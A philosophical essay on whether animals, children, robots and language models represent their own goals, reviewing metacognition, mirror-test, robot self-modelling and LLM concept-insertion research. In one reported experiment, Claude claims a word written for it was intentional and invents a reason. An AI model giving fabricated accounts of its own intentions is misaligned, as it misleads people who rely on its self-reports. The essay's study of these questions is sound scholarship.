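Evidence that animals represent their own mental states comes largely from tests they can decline. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested monkeys' memory. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the task, a monkey saw a picture and had to pick out the matching one after a delay. On some trials, it could decline the test and take a less preferred food. The monkeys remembered less after longer delays, and they declined tests after long delays. When they could decline, they remained accurate on the tests they took.

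Higher accuracy on tests a monkey chooses to take than on tests it has to take suggests that its choice depends on whether it remembers the picture. Suppose that after a long delay, a monkey remembers the picture on 50 of 100 trials and guesses among four pictures on the rest. If it has to take every test, it will get about 62 right. If it declines half of the tests at random, it will still get about 62 per cent of the others right. But if it declines exactly the tests on which it has forgotten the picture, it will get all the others right.

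The finding has held up well. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, obtained it in several new versions of the task. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys also tend to decline the memory test when they have seen no picture to remember. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) found that six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the time of the test.

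Animals that decline difficult trials may not be *representing* their own memory. Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue in *Comparative metacognition* that a first-order estimate of risk explains the behavior. Suppose a monkey gets its preferred food, worth 10, for passing a memory test, and another food, worth 5, for declining it. If the monkey's belief about which picture it saw has a strength of 0.8, the test is worth 8 and the monkey takes it. If the strength is 0.4, the test is worth only 4 and the monkey declines. The strength of the belief affects the choice, but the monkey doesn't need a further belief about that belief. The monkey can also search its memory during the delay for what was on the screen, and a weak answer will likewise lead it to decline.

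Hampton (2019) argues that some of this behaviour seems to rest on introspection of private mental states. Proust (2019) questions whether metacognition must involve a representation of a representation, an assumption she thinks the prefix "meta" encourages. If she is right, an animal could monitor its own memory without the kind of higher-order state that the necessity claim requires.

*Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four macaques could predict their own performance. A monkey chose between two patches of moving dots, then reported which way most of the dots in its chosen patch were moving. In one patch, the direction could be hard to see, but a correct answer always earned juice. In the other, the direction was obvious, but a correct answer earned juice only 10 to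 90 per cent of the time, depending on the number of dots. The chosen patch rotated before the monkey answered, so the monkey couldn't work out the answer in advance.

All four monkeys chose the harder patch more often when it was the better bet, although one of them took difficulty into account sensibly only when the dots were fairly easy to judge. The monkeys could have been making a prediction about themselves, but they might only have learned that choosing scattered dots is rewarded less often, as they had learned about small numbers of dots. Miyamoto and colleagues found that different prefrontal areas were involved when the chance of reward depended on how scattered the dots were and when it depended on their number. That is some evidence against the simpler explanation, though the areas might differ because scattered movement and small numbers look different.

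In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025), capuchins peeked more often when they lacked information about where food was or which cups would work. But they didn't adjust their search to the particular information they lacked, so they may have felt uncertain without knowing what they were uncertain about.

At most, these experiments show that monkeys know about their own memories, uncertainty and abilities. A monkey might know that it has forgotten a picture without representing its own desire for the food.

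### Marks in the mirror

In a mirror test, a researcher marks an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or scrapes the mark when it has a mirror but not otherwise. The psychologist Gordon Gallup first reported that chimpanzees could pass, and a few other species have passed since. Reiss (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, tested four belugas. Two used the mirror to examine themselves, and one of those two passed one of its mark tests.

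The cleaner wrasse is a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked the throats of nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Seven began by attacking their reflections. All nine then seemed to check whether the reflection moved with them, and six scraped their throats within two hours. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish must already have had a sense of self, because they responded too quickly to have learned one. However, the fish might have had a sense of their own movements and quickly learned how these matched the reflection's.

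In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) answer this with evidence from photographs, which, unlike reflections, don't move with the fish. After learning to use a mirror, wrasse attacked pictures with a stranger's face but not their own, even when their own face was on a stranger's body. They also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a mark on the throat, but not after seeing one of a marked stranger.

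Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish have a mental image of their own face and therefore have "private self-awareness". They take this term from the psychologist Alain Morin, who uses it for awareness of things others can't observe, such as emotions, goals and motives. But others can observe a face, and a fish could remember what its own looks like without representing anything it wants.

Unlike the shopper who chased his own reflection, a wrasse that passes the mirror test sees a mark on the body in the mirror and scrapes its own throat. This suggests that the fish has a simple first-person representation of its body, but recognising a mark on its throat is different from recognising what it is trying to do.

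Failing the mirror test is even harder to interpret than passing it. Kohda and colleagues report that 37 of 38 wrasse passed with a brown mark, which looks like a parasite, but none of ten passed with a blue or green one. Gorillas generally avoid looking at each other's faces, which may be why most of them fail. Some animals use mirrors without any sign of recognising themselves. *Crabs can't hide from an octopus with a mirror* (Bradford, 2026) reports that octopuses can work out where an item is from its reflection alone. Kohda and colleagues suspect that animals that use mirrors this way have already recognised themselves, but admit that marmosets are a difficult case. Marmosets can use a mirror to find hidden food, yet those with chocolate on their own heads tried to eat it off the reflection.

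### What children do and say

Klossek, Russell and Dickinson adapted the devaluation test for children by replacing food with cartoons. Children learned to touch one picture on a screen to see clips from one cartoon and another picture to see clips from a different one. The researchers then played the clips from one cartoon repeatedly. When the pictures returned but touching them no longer played any clips, children aged two to four more often touched the picture for the cartoon that had not been repeated.

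Training matters as well as age. In a later experiment with 42 three- and four-year-olds, children who had always been able to choose between the pictures showed the same preference, while those who had seen only one picture at a time touched both about equally.

| What children do | Typical age, or age tested |
|---|---|
| Search for a hidden toy, sometimes in the wrong place | 8 to 12 months |
| Recognise themselves in a mirror | Usually from about 18 to 24 months |
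| Talk about what they want | Often by about 2 years |
| Change what they do after devaluation | 2 to 4 years |
| Tell a partner who needs their help that they don't know something | 3 years |

Children don't clearly pass the devaluation test before they recognise themselves or talk about what they want. The test may miss younger children who act for the sake of an outcome, because it requires them to remember which picture produced which cartoon. But on current evidence, rats are a better example than infants of animals that act on the value of an outcome without knowing their own goals.

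A toddler who says "I want juice" may be asking for juice rather than describing her desire, so talk about wanting isn't clear evidence of self-representation. "I didn't mean to" would be better evidence because it distinguishes what she was trying to do from what happened, but children usually begin to say such things later.

Children may also know more about their own minds than they normally report. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, showed children three toy animals and then hid one in a box. In similar earlier experiments, children up to six often claimed to know which toy was in the box when they didn't. In this study, a partner who needed the answer asked the child for help. When three-year-olds could see the toy only through a blurry window, they said they didn't know which it was on 81 per cent of trials, compared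 with 2 per cent when they could see it clearly. When the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked instead, the figures were 45 and 5 per cent.

Further experiments gave mixed evidence about whether the partner's need for help explained the result. The children were also reporting what they knew, not what they intended. But if the way adults ask questions can hide a child's knowledge of her own ignorance, it might also hide her knowledge of her intentions.

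### Does the rat intend to get the food?

The argument against the necessity claim starts with a rat that presses a lever because it has learned that pressing brings food and because it currently values that food. The rat seems to be acting on purpose, and first-order states are enough to explain what it does. If it doesn't represent its own desire for the food, then it has an intention without representing any of its goal-directed states. One could make the same argument about an infant who reaches for a toy.

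Gennaro's view suggests the reply that these creatures do represent their own states, in a simple way. Gennaro (2016), in *Unconscious higher-order thoughts (HOTs) as pre-reflective self-awareness?*, agrees with the philosopher Mark Rowlands that many animals have a kind of self-awareness that doesn't involve reflecting on themselves, and suggests that it consists of unconscious higher-order thoughts. To have such a thought about its desires, a rat would need only some basic way of distinguishing itself from other things and some basic concept of wanting. It wouldn't need to reflect on those desires.

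This is possible, but the devaluation test gives us no reason to believe it, because the rat would behave the same way without the extra thought. The main reason for attributing such thoughts to animals is a separate argument about consciousness. If rats feel pain consciously and a conscious state requires a higher-order thought, then rats must have higher-order thoughts. Someone who already accepts Gennaro's theory can reasonably argue this way, but others may take the same reasoning as an objection to the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that philosophers sometimes judge theories of consciousness by what they imply about animals and infants. Even if the argument works for pain, it doesn't show that rats represent their goals, since their goals might all be unconscious.

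Rosenthal's essay *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025) describes an experimental strategy for showing that some animals have conscious states, and he thinks the strategy fits his higher-order theory. To support the necessity claim, a similar experiment would have to show that an animal was aware of what it was trying to do, not just of what it saw.

The other reply is to accept that rats and infants may not represent their goals, and to hold that they have purposes but not intentions in the full sense. Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs, so he would have to agree that the rat lacks intentions of the kind people have. Frankfurt might treat the rat's pressing like the spider's walking, as purposive movement but not "intentional action".

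As with Mrs GP's hand, this reply needs some standard for full intention other than self-representation. Bratman's planning theory again provides one, but if the rat lacks full intention because it doesn't plan, its lack of self-representation may be irrelevant. The chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to find a twig it can make into a tool is a harder case for the defender of the necessity claim, because it does seem to plan. To use this case as support, she would have to show that the chimpanzee represents its wish for termites as well as the termites and the twig.

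## Robots and language models that represent themselves

Researchers can't easily tell whether a chimpanzee represents its own wish for termites, because they can't look inside the animal and find the wish. They can inspect every number in a machine, and add or remove a self-model. This should make machines good for testing the sufficiency claim, but we first have to decide which of a machine's inner states are about its other states.

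### When a further step is higher-order

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which process information in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Suppose one layer turns a photograph into edges, and the next turns the edges into shapes. The second layer works on the first layer's representation, so we could call its activations a representation of a representation. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, object that by this standard almost every layer of every network would be higher-order. The second layer's activations represent shapes in the photograph, not the first layer.

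An estimate of confidence may not be higher-order either. Many networks end with a simple calculation that turns their outputs into probabilities, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and Kanai and his colleagues doubt that this is enough to count as higher-order. They propose that a higher-order state represents the *process* that produces a first-order state. If *f* is the process that turns a sound into a first-order representation, the higher-order state describes *f* rather than just transforming its output. They credit the core of this idea to Cleeremans.

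To show that a network can describe other networks, researchers trained thousands of small networks, each on patches from one kind of picture (aeroplanes, for example) or on one kind of sound. Each network learned to compress 256 numbers into 16, using 4,096 weights. A meta-network then received only the weights of these small networks and learned to summarise each set in 16 numbers. The researchers classified a new network by comparing its summary with those of networks whose training they knew.

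This method correctly sorted all 4,100 test networks into those trained on pictures and those trained on sounds, including networks trained on kinds of picture and sound that the meta-network had not been trained on. When the researchers compared raw weights instead of summaries, they classed every network as visual. The summaries were less reliable for identifying the exact kind of picture or sound, giving the right answer among 20 kinds 25.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent for someone who already knew whether the network had been trained on pictures or sounds.

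The meta-network represents other networks, not itself, and nothing uses its summaries for control. Its only input is the other networks' weights, which carry information about what a network has learned to do but not about what it is doing now. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that one brain area can't read the strengths of another area's connections, and suggest that an area might instead learn about a process by observing its inputs and outputs.

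Their definition fits some cases of self-awareness better than others. For example, a woman can notice that she wants tea without any idea of how the want arose. But the definition may help explain how a system could represent a state *as a goal*. The number 20 in a thermostat is a target rather than a forecast because of what the device does with it. To represent it as a target, the device would have to represent something about how it uses the number, not just store a second copy of it.

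### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported on a four-legged robot that started with no description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and could measure how far its body tilted. It built a self-model and used it as follows:

1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded the tilt.
2. Its program generated 15 candidate models of the body to account for the recording.
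3. The program searched for a movement about which the candidates disagreed as much as possible, and the robot made that movement.
4. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate candidate and tried out ways of moving forward in simulation.
5. The robot carried out the best of these gaits.

The third step saves much trial and error. Suppose one candidate has four separate legs and another has its limbs joined in a chain. If both predict a tilt of 10 degrees when a certain joint bends, bending that joint won't help the robot choose between them. If they predict 5 and 25 degrees respectively for another movement, a reading of 24 almost rules out the first. With the same number of movements, the robot was more likely to infer its shape correctly when it chose movements for which the candidates' predictions differed than when it moved at random.

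The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed modelling and testing, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and found a different gait that kept it moving forward.

Later robots learn their self-models from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts from a robot's current state whether its body occupies a given point in space. The model is accurate to about one per cent of the robot's workspace. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot that retrained its self-model after researchers fitted it with a damaged hind leg, and could then move forward again. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), a robot arm learned to predict its own shape accurately again after researchers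 bent one of its parts.

These self-models meet two of the conditions for recognising oneself doing something, because a change to a leg changes the model and a change to the model changes the gait. But they represent the robot's body, not its goals. The 2006 robot moved forward because its program scored simulated gaits by how far they went. If the researchers had scored them by how tightly the robot turned, it would have needed a different gait but exactly the same model of its body. Since the model stays the same whatever the robot is trying to do, it can't represent what the robot is trying to do.

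The robot did have one kind of information about its own representations, because it measured how much its candidate models disagreed. The disagreement was a fairly good guide to how wrong the models were, and the robot used it to choose its next movement. This may be a simple case of metacognition. But like the monkeys that declined a memory test, the robot was at most monitoring its knowledge, not its desires.

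### Models that describe their own habits

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions as an assistant. Its makers can get it to produce statements about itself by asking it questions, without having to add a display.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe their attitude to risk. The models gave answers such as "risk-seeking", as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each feature. A model might, for instance, have to give a flat's size twice as much weight as its rent. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't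 have done this just from general knowledge about how people choose flats.

These models have some accurate information about themselves, but they may not get it by monitoring anything. Training could store a fact about the model alongside the habit, much as someone might know she is impatient because her family has often told her so. In another experiment, researchers made a model risk-seeking by adding a single fixed pattern to its activations, and the model still described itself correctly. Another possible explanation, then, is that the pattern made both risky options and risk-related words more likely, in which case the description wouldn't depend on any representation of the habit. A habit also isn't an intention, since a careless driver can take risks all day without intending to.

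An obvious check is whether the model knows more about itself than an outsider could. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a different model trained on the same information. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. They propose a stricter test, in which a model's reports about itself must be more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same or less computation.

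Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* how easily an experiment can fail a test of this kind. In earlier work, researchers had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some examples, the model could often predict the group of a new sentence, which looked like knowledge of its own activity. But on one version of the task, a simple program did at least as well using only the initial encodings of the words, without the model's later processing. On another version, Singh's team redefined the groups so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group, so it had probably been classifying the sentences rather than its activations.

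### Inserting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's reports depend on its inner states by changing its activations, a change that an outsider who reads only the text can't detect. He first recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He then told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its processing, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

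A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an inserted thought and identified it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before using the word. Otherwise it could have written "dust" because of the insertion and then inferred the insertion from its own text. With the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms on 100 trials without an insertion. The insertions did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general bias towards yes does not explain the successes.

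Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had argued in 2025 that a report is introspective only if the state it describes causes it. Lindsey sets a similar condition, which he calls grounding, and adds three others. The report must be accurate. The state must influence the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. And the model must represent the state as a state of its own before describing it, so saying "love" under the influence of an inserted concept doesn't count. On successful trials, his experiment is good evidence that the first three of these four conditions are met. He says he has only indirect evidence for the last, the one that matters for higher-order representation.

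Researchers have since repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two models and found no false alarms in 30 control trials with one and 50 with the other. But when the models detected an insertion, they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on a third model, which detected them 38.2 per cent of the time on average. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and 63 of them never. Garlic and thunderstorms were easier to detect than irony and pillows.

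The answers may also understate what happens inside the model. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), evidence of an insertion appears in a model's middle layers and weakens in the last few, before it can affect the answer. The paper also cites an experiment in which suppressing the activity that leads a model to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. So a model's reported success rate depends partly on how its makers trained it to answer such questions.

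### Noticing something odd

In Lindsey's experiment, a model could answer correctly by detecting that something was unusual, without representing the insertion as a change to its own activity. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. The two explanations of a correct answer predict different responses only on these trials.

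| What the researchers did | Answer from a model that detects insertions | Answer from a model that detects anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No insertion | No insertion |
| Inserted a concept into the activations | Insertion | Insertion |
| Pushed the concept through the prompt | No insertion | Insertion |

Two of the models the researchers tested had matched Claude's pattern on the first two kinds of trial, but both often reported an insertion on the third. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the two interventions apart.

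This result undermines the claim that these models detect insertions as such, but it doesn't prove that they lack higher-order states. A person may notice a tune running through her head without knowing whether she has just heard it or made it up. Singh and colleagues accept this, and add that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model has such states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total strength of its activations passed a threshold, without being self-aware. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could sometimes name an inserted concept and also copy out an unrelated sentence exactly, so they don't always confuse inserted concepts with text.

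### "Did you mean to say that?"

Only one of Lindsey's experiments is about intention. He showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, choosing a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. If he had inserted the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the answer, it more often claimed that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Inserting a different concept, or inserting bread after the answer, didn't have the same effect.

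The model's claim therefore depends on its earlier state as well as the visible conversation. Lindsey describes this as consulting a prior intention. A description that assumes less is that the model checks whether a word fits the activity just before it, as a comparator checks a sensation against a prediction. This check requires a record of the earlier activity, but the model need not represent that activity as an intention.

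The experiment also resembles Wegner and Wheatley's cursor study, in which people were more inclined to say they had intended a stop if they had heard a matching word shortly before. Lindsey typed the word "bread", but Claude claimed it as its own when a matching concept came first. So the best evidence that a language model can report an intention comes from cases where the reported intention didn't produce the word, which is a reason not to accept such reports without other evidence.

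### Definitions that leave out the self

Several definitions for recognising intentions or goals in a machine don't mention self-models. In a 2024 definition by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if causing it was part of the reason for the agent's choice. The test is whether another choice would have been just as good if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a woman opens a window to cool the room and lets in traffic noise. If the room were certain to cool by itself, she might as well have left the window shut, so she intended to cool it. If the noise were certain anyway, she would still have had a reason to open the window, so she didn't intend the noise. Applying the test requires knowing her options and what she values, but not whether she represents either as her own.

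Matt MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness by prediction. A mouse in a maze is directed at cheese to the extent that we can predict its turns by assuming it is trying to get as much cheese as possible. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about get the same score. Even when there is cheese, the goal might be this piece, any cheese, or a full stomach. They conclude that the measure reflects how well an observer's model fits the mouse rather than what the mouse itself is like.

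The argument about cheese goes too far. Researchers can narrow down a goal with further tests, as they did when they put rats off one food and saw which action the rats then performed less often. They may never find a single exact description of the goal, but the results still depend on the rat.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system's goals have to be inside it. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups, and found that another program couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. Kanai's method also failed on raw weights and succeeded only after the meta-network had summarised them, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the program they used may explain their failure. Sorting points is also a poor example of having a goal.

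If they are right, though, the sufficiency claim has a problem, because some goal-directed systems may have no inner state that stands for their goal, and so no such state to represent. Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that mice can track their progress through a task without explicitly representing its goal. Such a system could learn its goal only by interpreting its own behaviour, as an observer would.

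The philosopher Christian List defends a more realist view. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will:

- The system acts towards goals on the basis of beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the relevant state it wouldn't have acted as it did, and with that state it would act the same way in similar circumstances.

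Unlike Dennett, List treats a successful explanation in terms of beliefs and desires as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He would deny that a thermostat or a simple chess computer has free will, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choices. He would presumably say the same of the fuel-saving Device E, despite its self-model. A complex AI system might qualify if we had no other practicable way to explain it. His conditions for free will don't require a system to represent its own beliefs or desires, and he holds that free will neither requires consciousness nor follows from it.

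Defenders of the necessity claim can again reply that these accounts define something less than genuine intention, but the accounts let us measure agency and self-representation separately. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a numerical "intention quotient" for autonomous systems to help decide who is responsible when one causes harm.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues also distinguish the two in their 2023 list of features that might indicate consciousness in AI systems. One item, drawn from higher-order theories, is monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. Another is agency, which they describe as learning from feedback and selecting outputs to pursue goals. A system can have either without the other. The 2006 robot's body model is closest to a third item, modelling how a system's outputs affect its inputs. A fourth item does combine monitoring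 with action, since it requires a system to act on beliefs that it revises in response to its own monitoring. But the list is about consciousness, so it doesn't settle what intention itself requires, even if a system with every item might be a good candidate for *conscious* intention.

### Words learned from people

Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people explain what they meant to do, apologise for accidents and describe what is on their minds. A model can learn when such sentences are appropriate without having the states they describe. It would then produce "I was trying to help" in much the same circumstances as a person, and the sentence would be evidence about the people who wrote the text. Baker raised a related objection, that a computer's printed "I" is only another name for the machine.

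Children also learn to talk about intentions by listening to other people, so the source of the words can't be the whole problem. But we have other evidence about children. A toddler reaches for things and protests when she doesn't get them long before she can say "I didn't mean to". With a language model, fluent talk about intentions may be the first evidence we get, and the model would probably produce it whether or not it had intentions. Lindsey found that models trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants, often claimed to detect inserted thoughts when there were none. Even Claude's successful reports included details, such as how the thought felt, that Lindsey couldn't check.

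Reports become better evidence when researchers change the state and the report changes with it. So far they have done this mostly for single concepts, and none of the states they changed were goals. The robots have useful self-models and behave in goal-directed ways, but their self-models don't include their goals. Language models make many statements about their goals, but nobody has shown that these statements come from a representation of a goal that guides their behaviour. None of these systems clearly meets the condition in the sufficiency claim, so none can confirm or refute it. Like Device D, though, they count against versions of the claim with easier conditions, on which modelling its own body or describing itself correctly is enough to give a system intentions.

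A better test would use a software agent that plans journeys. Researchers would locate the state that makes it aim to arrive by noon, and a second state that represents this aim and affects how the agent revises its plans. They would change the aim and check whether the second state changed to match. Then they would remove the second state and see which abilities the agent lost. If it still compared routes, ruled out trains that clashed with its plan and found another route when a train was cancelled, it could still do most of what Bratman thinks intentions are for. If it lost these abilities, the self-representation would have contributed to them, and the researchers could ask whether a first-order state could do the same job.
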